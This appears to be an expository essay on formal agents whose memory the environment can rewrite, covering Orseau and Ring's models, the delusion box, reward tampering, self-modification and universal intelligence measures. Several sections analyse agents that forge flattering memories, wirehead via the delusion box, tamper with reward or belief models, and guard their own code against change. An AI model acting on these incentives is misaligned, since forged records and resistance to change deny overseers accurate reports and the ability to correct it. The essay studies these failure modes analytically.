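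### What if somebody else wrote the recorded actions?

To apply Ortega's rule, an agent must know which entries it wrote. In his model, the agent and the world write to one stream of symbols, and a gate determines whose turn it is. Without a record of the gate, the agent can't separate its actions from its observations. Someone who can alter the memory can insert a false action or change the record of whose turn it was, so an entry that looks like the agent's own choice may actually be an observation.

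The agent therefore has to treat its whole memory as something it now observes. If it knows its policy π, it can give each environment a weight proportional to

the prior weight of the environment · the discounted probability that π, acting in it, would lead to this memory.

This corrected version of Orseau and Ring's average shows when Ortega's rule is right. In an environment that never alters the record, the agent must have taken the recorded actions. The probability that π would choose those actions, given the entries before each one, is the same in every such environment. It therefore cancels when the agent compares these environments, and only the observations affect the comparison.

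The policy's probability of taking the recorded actions doesn't cancel when the agent compares an honest environment with one that tampers, because in the second the agent may have done something other than what its memory records. Suppose its policy is to pull the left lever 90 per cent of the time, and it gives a 1 per cent probability to a tamperer who fills in every recorded action by tossing a coin. If it finds a single "right" in its memory, the probability of tampering rises to about 5 per cent, and if it finds five in a row, to 97 per cent. If its policy would never pull the right lever, a single "right" proves that the record is false, as in Theorem 1.

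So the rule that actions aren't evidence holds when the agent chooses an action, but not when it later reads a recorded action in a memory it doesn't trust. This exception doesn't bring back the false confidence that Ortega warns about, because a recorded action can't favour one honest environment over another. Ortega's own agent could also make the check, by calculating the probability that its rule for choosing actions gave to each recorded action, based on the entries before it.

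An agent that labelled all five entries as its own choices would leave the probability of tampering at 1 per cent. An agent that averaged over all action sequences would do the same, because it would assume that it had chosen its own actions by tossing coins.

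## Would an agent alter its own memory, and could it protect it?

An agent has a reason to falsify its memory if its utility depends on what the memory holds. This is the case in Orseau and Ring's value formula, where the term u(o) depends on the environment's latest output, which is the agent's next memory state. An agent that cares about what really happens, and judges the future by its present beliefs, has no reason to make its memory falsely favorable, though it can have other reasons to edit it. Protecting the memory is difficult because the agent can affect it only by acting on the environment.

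### A flattering memory

Suppose an agent looks after a crop. If it waters the field, the crop survives the day with probability 0.9, and the memory's last entry correctly reads "crop alive" or "crop dead". Another action leaves the field dry and forges the entry by making the environment write "crop alive". If u is 1 when the last entry reads "crop alive" and 0 otherwise, watering has an expected utility of 0.9 per day and forging has 1, so the optimal policy forges the entry every day.

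The forging policy has the highest value even though V(π) uses the true history, which includes every forgery, so the agent is not mistaken about the facts. It gains only by changing what its memory will hold at later steps. Erasing memories of low rewards gains it nothing, since each reward counts when it arrives.

One remedy is to replace u(o) with u(hao), the utility of the true history, which the formula already contains. The utility can then be 1 only if the entry reads "crop alive" and the agent really watered the field, so forging the entry gains the agent nothing. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) make a general claim of this kind in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. If some deterministic policy reliably performs a task, there is a reward function of the full history that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. They doubt that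 this is practical, since programming the policy directly would usually be easier.

It also requires a true history. A reward function that takes an editable memory as its input gives the same reward for the same entries, no matter who wrote them, but a designer who compares policies in advance can use the true history. Even that history contains only actions and memory states, so a utility about the crop itself would have to depend on the environment program's work tape, and somebody would have to specify which symbols on that tape represent a living crop.

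### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau study an agent that can control its own inputs. Their "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The box applies the program to the world's observation and passes the result to the agent. They assume the agent has explored enough to be fairly confident that the box exists.

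The box changes the agent's inputs, so the agent's record of what it received stays accurate. But in the memory model, the input is the agent's entire next memory state, so the box would let the agent write its own memory.

A **reward-seeking** agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be its probability that the box exists and r̄ its expected reward per step without the box. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds if r̄ is one half. It can leave the rest of each observation unchanged and go on learning about the world.

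A goal-seeking agent gains a value of 1 only the first time its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. If the box can produce suitable observations in 2 steps and the real task takes 12, the agent uses the box when P exceeds 2^(−10), about 0.1 per cent.

The **prediction-seeking** agent makes the box output something predictable. Many possible worlds contain a box, and together they have more prior weight than the one true world. The agent therefore needs fewer errors to become confident that there is a box than to learn how its world works. Like the goal-seeking agent, it has to replace the observations it gets from the world, so it can no longer see what happens there.

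A **knowledge-seeking** agent gains by ruling out hypotheses. If it chooses what the box shows, every hypothesis that includes the box predicts the result, so the observation rules none of them out. Only observations from the world can do that, so the agent has no lasting use for the box.

Ring and Orseau argue for these results but don't prove them, as with their claims about watches. Their conclusion about the knowledge-seeking agent is the most limited, because it covers only an optimal version that already knows the true environment when it plans, and it rules out only consistent use of the box. They expect the learning version to behave similarly.

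In Muehlhauser's interview, Orseau explains that an agent can't introduce new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would introduce. He suspects that knowledge is the only non-trivial goal with this property. He also accepts that the original agent's attraction to noise could count as self-delusion.

But if an agent's utility depends only on its memory, an agent that can edit that memory can fake knowledge. In the diary example, the agent's utility after 0101 is about −0.04. If it changes the diary to 0110, only the fair-coin hypothesis still fits, and its utility rises to about −0.008. The agent has learned nothing and now believes something false. The argument about the delusion box fails here because the edited record no longer shows that the agent chose the entries.

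Basing this utility on the true history would remove the incentive to forge memories, but it would give the agent credit for knowledge it had lost. For example, an agent that read a library and then forgot all of it would rate itself as well informed as it was before forgetting.

### Losing the ability to choose

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) lets an agent change its own code, which the environment can read but not write. It tests different agents with the Simpleton Gambit, which LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes as an offer of extremely high reward if the agent makes itself unable to take anything but a default action from then on. A utility maximiser accepts if no alternative is worth more, but does very badly if it has misjudged the offer. Agents in this model are mortal in the sense that they can lose the ability to pursue their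 goals.

Erasing an agent's memory can have the same effect as changing its code, because a deterministic agent whose memory stays blank repeats one action forever.

Ring and Orseau also let the environment write the agent's code. They compare the other agents with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code is unchanged. In a special case, the agent's code can only be replaced with that of a simpleton, which always sets the delusion box to give a reward of 0. The optimal reward-seeking agent sets the box to give 1, so it receives full reward exactly when its code is intact. It therefore behaves like the survival agent.

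Before using the box, a goal-seeking agent might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because learning about threats means accepting observations that it may fail to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, but it gains no knowledge just by surviving.

Survival can also conflict with learning. Suppose an environment deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes action 0. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it never tries action 0 again, even if the danger has passed. The agent with the crop has a similar incentive to guard its false record, since correcting it would reduce the agent's utility.

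### Judging the future by present standards

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove theorems about three agents, each with a different way of valuing changes to itself. All three can change their utility function at any step, which also changes their later policy.

| Agent | Utility used to value the future | Policy assumed for later actions | Result |
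|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility it will have then | Its present policy | Adopting a utility that is always 1 is optimal |
| Ignorant | Its present utility | Its present policy | It is indifferent to changes and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present utility | The policy it will have then | Its later actions are as good as the original policy's, by its original utility |

For example, a chess program might discover a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent uses the command. The realistic agent doesn't use it, because it sees that its later self would have no reason to win at chess. The ignorant agent expects to play equally well whether or not it uses the command.

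AIXI plans as if it will never forget anything, so it has no reason to avoid having its memory erased. The ignorant agent treats its code in the same way.

The theorem about realistic agents doesn't cover edits to memory, because it assumes that every later policy receives the complete history and that self-modification doesn't affect the agent's beliefs about its next observation. Everitt and colleagues also note that an agent could keep its utility function and alter the observations that go into it. The agent with the crop does this because it judges the future by its present utility function, which is highest when the memory reads "crop alive".

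The reward-tampering paper addresses altered observations. In one example, a robot is meant to bring diamonds to a goal area, but it can add fake diamonds to what it sees, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Everitt and colleagues examine a proposal by Hibbard to base the reward on the agent's beliefs instead of its latest observation. A robot that has added a fake diamond to its view should still believe that no real one is there.

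The agent can then tamper in a new way, by changing the predictive model that turns observations into beliefs. Suppose one model represents 90 per cent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). Replacing the first model with the second can reverse the reward without changing anything in the world.

The remedy is for the agent to evaluate the future using its present model. If it considers how a new model would change its later actions, it may want to preserve the present one. If it plans as though its later actions will follow the present model, it has no incentive to influence the model. These conclusions come from causal diagrams, which can rule out an incentive but can't establish one. They also assume that the agent's beliefs summarise its real actions and observations, so they don't cover an agent that overwrites the stored summary.

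### Does a reason to edit memory remain?

An agent that judges the future by its present utility and beliefs has no reason to edit its memory if several conditions hold. Its utility must depend on events outside its memory, its record must be complete apart from any edits it makes, and storing that record must use no resources. Others must not react to what the memory holds, and the later agent must follow the plan that the present agent would choose for it.

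An agent gains nothing by replacing a true record in its memory with a false one. For any plan that includes such an edit, another plan keeps the true record and then takes the same actions the agent would have taken after reading the false one, which leads to the same events. This second plan is always possible because complete histories never repeat, so the agent can choose a separate action for each. Everitt and colleagues' two papers don't contain this argument, but it follows the same principle of valuing the future by present standards.

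The crop example fails the condition about utility, and so does a surprise-seeking agent in one of Ring and Orseau's arguments. This agent gains 1 whenever its observation differs from its prediction. In a simple world it soon runs out of surprises, but it could erase its memory and be surprised by the same things again. Those surprises would be real, so the incentive remains even if the agent judges them by its present beliefs.

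An agent can also benefit from editing its memory because of how others will react. The travellers to Shangri-La can enter only if they forget which road they took, so anyone who wants to enter badly enough has a reason to forget. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that if others can partly observe an agent's utility function, changing it may help the agent bargain, make promises or resist blackmail. An agent might similarly forget a secret so that nobody could force the agent to reveal it. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent's beliefs and predictive model are private. That assumption does not hold in Orseau and Ring's model, where the environment writes the agent's memory and can respond to its contents.

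An agent may also have reason to falsify its memory if it expects its goals to change. Suppose a robot values diamonds now but knows that somebody will soon make it value rocks. If it records a distant diamond as a rock, its later self may bring the diamond to the goal area, so the false record is an improvement by the robot's present utility and beliefs.

Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* concludes that wireheading (an agent's direct stimulation of its own reward mechanism) remains an unsolved problem for sufficiently capable self-improving agents. The argument above is consistent with this conclusion, because it assumes a utility that already refers to the right events and doesn't explain how to build one.

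### Can encryption protect a memory?

An agent could try to authenticate its record with a secret key. After each step, it would calculate a short tag from the record and the key, then store the tag in memory. Later it would recalculate the tag, and a mismatch would reveal a change to the record. A forger without the key would have to guess the new tag.

This works only if the agent can get the tag into its memory. In the constant environment, which always outputs the same string, nothing the agent does can put a tag there. Orseau and Ring's other example is a world that always shows 0. Strictly, an agent with two levers could write a tag in that world at one bit per pull, because the memory also records its actions. But in a world where the choice of lever matters, it would have to choose between writing the tag and pulling the better lever.

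The key also has to be stored in the agent's program, because an environment that writes the whole memory can read a key kept in memory. Some environments will still contain the key by chance. If the key consists of 128 random bits, an environment program that includes it is generally about 128 bits longer than one that doesn't, so its prior weight is lower by a factor of about 2^128. Encryption therefore makes successful forgery very improbable but not impossible. If the environment can read the agent's code, as in the work on mortality, it can copy the key from there, so it avoids this reduction in prior weight.

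Even if the key is secure, an environment can save a memory state with its valid tag and restore both later. The tag will still match, so the agent would need a trustworthy clock to notice that the state is old. A tag also can't prevent erasure or recover what the memory held before.

Orseau tells Muehlhauser that security by obfuscation can only delay people who hack memories. Everitt and colleagues similarly doubt that isolation or encryption can stop an agent from tampering with its own reward, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They prefer to remove the agent's incentive to tamper. This seems right for memory too, because an agent that can authenticate its true record can also authenticate a false one.

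### Copies and notes

Redundant copies protect memory well against accidental changes. If each copy of a bit has an independent 10 per cent chance of changing, a majority vote among three copies is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, and a vote among five is wrong 0.9 per cent of the time.

Redundant copies are much less useful against an environment that writes the whole memory, because it can change all the copies at once. A program that changes every copy in the same way is only slightly longer than one that changes a single copy. A universal prior therefore gives coordinated tampering far more weight than it would have if errors in the copies were independent.

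Notes kept outside the memory can help if the environment treats them differently from the memory. The forum post *How to Disentangle the Past and the Future* observes that a memoryless agent's past is connected to its future only through the outside world. A comment on the post suggests treating memory as part of the environment by giving the agent actions for reading and writing it. But the agent would still need a little internal memory to hold what it had just read, unless each action combined reading with a response.

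The absent-minded driver shows how much an unreliable note can be worth. Suppose he makes a mark on his dashboard when he passes the first exit, and the mark disappears before the second with probability e. If he exits whenever he sees the mark, and otherwise continues with probability p, his expected payoff is

4p − 3ep².

With no usable mark, e is 1 and the best payoff is 4/3, as before. If the mark disappears one time in ten, he should always continue when he doesn't see it, and his payoff is 3.7. Even a mark that disappears nine times in ten raises the best payoff to 1.48.

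A forged mark does more damage, because it can make him take the first exit, which leads to the dangerous area. If somebody forges a mark before half his trips, and real marks never disappear, he averages 2 by trusting every mark. That is still better than ignoring the marks, but once forged marks appear on more than two thirds of trips, ignoring them is better than always trusting them.

### When should an agent forget?

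Real agents have limited storage. A memory of N bits has only 2^N possible states, so an agent that keeps receiving new information must eventually discard some of it or stop recording. Orseau tells Muehlhauser that practical approximations of AIXI may need to compress the history, possibly with some loss.

A universal prior can be used to measure how much losing a memory worsens an agent's forecasts. Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 tosses of a coin whose bias it doesn't know. The number of heads takes only about 10 bits to store. If the tosses are independent and the bias is fixed, the probability of the record depends only on that number, so the agent can discard the order without affecting its forecasts.

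But the prior also includes programs in which the order matters. One generates 1,000 tosses and then repeats them forever. Suppose it is 20 bits longer than an otherwise identical program that keeps tossing the coin. Both predict the first 1,000 tosses equally well, so the repeating program has about a millionth of the other's weight. Discarding the order saves about 990 bits, but the agent then can't predict the repetition if it happens, which is very unlikely.

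No detail is completely useless under a universal prior. For any two different histories, some program continues one with 0 and the other with 1. An agent that merges those histories into a single memory state can't predict both continuations correctly. How much an agent loses by forgetting a detail depends on the weight of the hypotheses that use it and on how much better the agent could act if it remembered. Since no program can calculate those weights exactly, a practical agent has to estimate which details are worth keeping.

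The agent must also account for its own rule for forgetting when it later uses the memory. Suppose it saves space by deleting every dry day from its diary, and after a year it has 36 entries, all for wet days. If it treats them as a complete record, it will predict rain almost every day. Even if it knows the rule, it can't work out how often it rains without knowing how many days have passed. Storing the number of days would take only nine more bits.

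## How should intelligence be measured when the agent's memory is part of the world?

The best-known formal measure of intelligence is the reward an agent would earn on average across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the score of a policy π as

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ) over all environments μ,

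where V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a program can compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is. A very complicated world that gives full reward whatever the agent does is easy, but it still has a low weight.

The limit on total reward replaces a time discount. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 at every step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 at each step. After 100 steps the first has 90 and the second has 36, but the second overtakes it after 640 steps. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count, and Legg and Hutter didn't want a free parameter for this. With the limit, each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time.

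Υ scores policies that are functions of the true history. Such a policy gives a probability to each action after each complete sequence of actions, observations and rewards, and the formula has no term for what the agent remembers. An agent that does its own forgetting, for example by deleting every dry day from its diary, still acts as a function of the true history, so Υ can score it. But if the environment alters the memory without the agent observing it, the same actions and observations can leave different memories in different environments, and the agent's behaviour is no longer a function of the history alone.

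### Scoring a policy that sees only its memory

Orseau and Ring choose a policy in advance using V(π), which already scores policies whose only input is a memory state. The formula changes little, but some well-known claims no longer hold as stated.

Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that AIXI has the highest score on the universal intelligence measure. This can be false when an agent's memory returns to an earlier state. In the environment of Orseau and Ring's Theorem 3, AIXI earns 0, while an agent that chooses its actions by flipping a fair coin averages 1/2. The measure therefore ranks the coin-flipping agent above AIXI if its prior gives this environment enough weight.

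Υ also gives the same score to any two agents that differ only after histories they could never produce. Suppose one agent always pulls the left lever. Another does the same, except that it would pull the right lever if it remembered having done so before. Neither ever pulls the right lever, so their scores are equal. An environment that writes "right, 1" into their memories can make them act differently and reward only one of them. The reality check, which makes an agent freeze after an impossible history, changes behavior only after such histories, so it can't affect Υ but can affect V(π).

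AIXI is still Pareto optimal when the environment can alter its memory, but only because Pareto optimality is such a weak property. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy and any supposedly better one, they construct an environment that leads to a point where the two act differently, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever otherwise. This is even easier for an environment that can write to the agent's memory, because it can write a state in which the two policies act differently.

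### The agent as a block of bits

V(π) still assumes that the agent's program is safe and that something outside the world runs it. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) removes both assumptions in three steps.

They begin with Russell's bounded optimality, which judges a policy by how well it does on a particular computer with limited time and memory. At each step the agent's program πₜ outputs an action and also the program that will replace it:

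V(πₜ, h) = the sum over a and πₜ₊₁ of πₜ(a, πₜ₊₁ | last observation) · the sum over o of ρ(o | h, a) · [ γₜ · u(hao) + V(πₜ₊₁, hao) ].

The program receives only the latest observation. To remember anything older, it has to write that information into its successor, so memory and code share the same limited space.

In the second step, the environment can write to that space. The agent proposes a next program π′, but the environment decides what the next program πₜ₊₁ really is:

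V(πₜ, h) = the sum over π′ of πₜ(π′) · the sum over πₜ₊₁ of ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h, π′) · [ γₜ · u(hπ′πₜ₊₁) + V(πₜ₊₁, hπ′πₜ₊₁) ].

Here h lists all the programs and proposals up to and including πₜ. Separate actions and observations are no longer necessary, because the environment can read the agent's output from the proposal and write new input into the next program. No agent can do as well as every other agent in all such environments, since an environment can give 0 to one particular program and 1 to all the others.

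An outside machine still runs the program in this second version, and it finishes any calculation instantly. The third step gives that job to the environment. The factor πₜ(π′) becomes the environment's own probability that the running program produces π′, and the two sums merge into one:

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = the sum over πₜ of ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ].

The best agent is the initial block π₁ of at most l bits that has the highest V(π₁). The limit l is the number of bits that the programmers are prepared to write. It applies only at the start, because afterwards the environment determines the agent's size and how much it can compute.

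This formula doesn't distinguish memory from code, or true memories from false ones. The true history is the sequence of blocks, and any tampering is part of ρ. The formula also contains no choices after the first, so an agent's beliefs about its past can't depend on a policy it has yet to choose. Orseau and Ring let the later "blocks" cover the entire environment, so u can depend on the state of the world instead of on the agent's record of it. That would remove the incentive to forge a favorable memory, if someone could specify the right u.

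Their illustration is a cellular automaton in which the agent is a square of cells. Its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives somewhere. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may need to learn about gliders and avoid them.

Suppose a world has two levers, left (0) and right (1), and gives a reward of 1 whenever a pull differs from the one before. The agent is a block of three bits. The first bit is the lever to pull if the memory holds 0, the second is the lever to pull if it holds 1, and the third is the memory itself. After each pull, the world stores the lever's number in the memory bit. Of the eight possible blocks, only 100 and 101 keep switching levers, and they earn a reward on every pull after the first. The other six pull the same lever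 forever and earn nothing.

Suppose that after each pull there is a 10 per cent chance that the world resets the memory bit to 0. This does no harm after a left pull, because the bit is already 0. The two good blocks still earn a reward on about 95 per cent of pulls in the long run. If the resets were independent, a longer block that stored three copies of the bit and took a majority vote would earn a reward on about 99 per cent. Damage to the code is worse, because if the world flips either of the first two bits once, the agent pulls one lever for the rest of its life.

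### Is the definition too general?

Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture all the problems of an agent inside its world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Orseau had answered similar complaints years earlier in his interview with Muehlhauser. One complaint was that an arbitrary block of bits is hardly an agent. He replied that the usual framework of inputs and outputs also covers stones, which ignore their input and always give the same output. He added that a real artificial agent might copy itself or split across many machines, so nobody could draw a clear line around it. Another complaint was that the model is too difficult to work with, and he replied that the difficulty comes from the real world.

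This defends the model's realism well, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt whether anything follows from the model. For any ρ and l, there are only finitely many initial blocks, so one of them must have the highest value, but the definition doesn't help to find it. AIXI's formula, by contrast, gives an action for every history, and there are theorems about how well AIXI predicts. In the embedded model nearly everything depends on ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into the ρ of our universe. A high score may not require intelligence either, since in the cellular automaton a tough heart that never reacts to anything could outlast a clever one.

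One objection, from an online forum, is that nobody can write a near-optimal program without knowing how the computer works. In the lever example, another computer might treat the first bit as the memory and the last two as the instructions. On that machine, 100 and 101 pull one lever forever, and only 010 and 110 keep switching. No three-bit block works on both machines, so if ρ gives them equal weight, even the best block earns only half the reward. A universal prior spreads its weight over far more than two machines.

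The proposed remedy starts from a particular computer and its rules. It multiplies the weight of a course of events by a number p between 0 and 1 each time the computer breaks a rule, for example because somebody rewrites its memory. If p is 0, tampering is impossible and the result is like Υ with limited computing power. If p is 1, the result is Orseau and Ring's measure with a universal prior. If p is between 0 and 1, the agent can rely on its hardware while allowing for interference.

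Penalizing every violation seems too harsh when tampering is regular. If p is 1/10 and something resets the memory at every step, a future with 20 more resets has its weight reduced by a factor of 10^20. An agent that had already been through a hundred resets would still plan as if they were about to stop. A later version of the proposal avoids this by conditioning the ordinary universal prior on the computer having obeyed its rules until the agent started. Orseau and Ring also allow ρ to include whatever the designers know about the world, which could mean a manual for the computer. So the objection applies to a purely universal ρ, but not to the measure itself.

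### Can an agent trust its next version?

In this model, an agent's later versions are part of the world, so it has to predict what they will do. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent that changes itself only if it has a proof that the change is safe. The agent has a default action and a component that may suggest a different one, along with a formal proof that the suggestion has at least as high an expected utility. If the proof is valid, the agent follows the suggestion. The paper's model also covers tampering, by including a chance that the boundary between agent and world breaks down before the next step.

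Suppose the agent receives a suggestion to become a new version that works in the same way. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one can approve it only by assuming that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same formal system, that system is making the assumption about its own proofs, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove anything, including falsehoods. Without the assumption, the agent can't justify even obviously safe changes.

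An agent that trusts itself too much can fail to achieve its goal. Suppose its goal is to have a button pressed, no matter when. It reasons that waiting is fine because its next version will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will press it later. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. In the first, the agent uses a series of formal systems, each of which trusts the one below it, but an agent that starts with the seventh can rewrite itself only seven times. In the second, the series is infinite, and each system trusts the next one only about a limited class of statements, such as whether the agent avoids some disaster during its first n steps. If the utility is a discounted sum over time, an agent can put its safety proofs in this form and justify any number of rewrites.

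Orseau and Ring argued that their measure avoids self-reference because it calculates the value of each initial block and picks the block with the highest value, whether or not that block reasons about itself. This is true of the definition, but Fallenstein and Soares point out that a self-improving agent faces the same problem as its programmers each time it chooses its next version, and must solve it from inside the world.

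### How much depends on the reference machine?

Υ and V(π) depend on the prior weights, and so does the embedded measure if ρ is universal. The weights depend on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter's earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, fixes one machine because changing it shifts K by at most a constant. This bound limits the extra errors of a predictor, but it doesn't limit an agent's errors in the same way, because an agent may never try the action that would correct its beliefs.

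To show how serious this is, Leike and Hutter add to the prior an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, and they give it 99 per cent of the total weight. The prior is still universal, because every other environment keeps 1 per cent of its old weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, even "do nothing", some universal prior gives a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Both results seem to apply to V(π) too, because the environments it covers include those that don't alter memory.

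Such machines are hard to rule out in a principled way. Requiring that the chosen machine and a standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program would not exclude the prior that makes AIXI stick to a given simple policy unless its expected reward falls below 1/1000. Under that prior, simulating the standard machine takes only ten extra bits, and simulation in the other direction also takes a short program. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard. Müller tried to derive natural weights from how easily machines simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to use the universal machine with the fewest states. That would settle the choice, but nothing guarantees a sensible prior.

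The time discount is a second free choice, and it affects how much harm the choice of universal machine can do. For an agent that cares only about its first m steps, Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine on which every policy is equally good. When there are two actions, each program on this machine begins with m bits that determine the steps at which it swaps them. Averaged over all patterns of swaps, the agent's actions make no difference to what it observes. The result fails on that machine if the agent lives longer than m steps.

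A short horizon can also help. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and its prior leads it to expect endless punishment unless it follows a policy that gets only every third bit right. An agent that cares about the future will follow that policy and predict worse than if it guessed by flipping a coin, but one that cares only about its next reward will ignore the threat and learn to predict well.

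Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward doesn't really remove the choice of discount, because some environments give reward early and others late, and the reference machine determines which of them have short programs. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) follows the same approach and calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial". In the embedded measure the discount is explicit again, and it counts the environment's steps, which the agent may have no way to observe. But it serves only as a preference, and not also as a guide to when a memory state might occur.

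### Can anyone run such a test?

Legg and Veness note that Υ is a theoretical definition and isn't suitable for testing real agents directly. Alexander and colleagues come closer to a practical test with "extended environments", which simulate a copy of the agent. Their formal measure has the same form as Υ, with these environments added to the sum, so it can't be computed exactly either. But they have published a library of extended environments that ordinary learning algorithms can run in.

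Two of these environments concern memory. One rewards the agent for acting as it would if only its last few turns had happened, and the other for acting as if some invented turns had come before the real ones. Both test whether an agent can work out what it would do with a different past, without altering its own memory. An agent needs the same ability to check its recorded actions against its policy.

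Results for another environment in the library suggest that common algorithms are bad at this kind of reasoning. On a quarter of turns the agent sees a button, and it gains 1 for pressing it and loses 1 for not pressing it. On the other turns there is no button, and the agent loses 1 if it would have pressed one and gains 1 if it wouldn't have. Always pressing averages −0.5 per turn, never pressing averages +0.5, and tossing a coin averages 0. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard algorithms for 100,000 steps each, with five random seeds, and all four did worse than tossing a coin. The best averaged −0.24, and the other three averaged between −0.45 and −0.50.

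The same software could probably support a real test of altered memory. Its environments can already train copies of an agent on any history. To simulate tampering, an environment would need to put such a copy in the agent's place and count the copy's rewards. This would take little compute if the environment trained the copy on the false history as the run proceeded. Changing an early entry would take much more, because the environment would have to train a new copy from the beginning. Doing that at each of 100,000 steps would take about five billion training steps.
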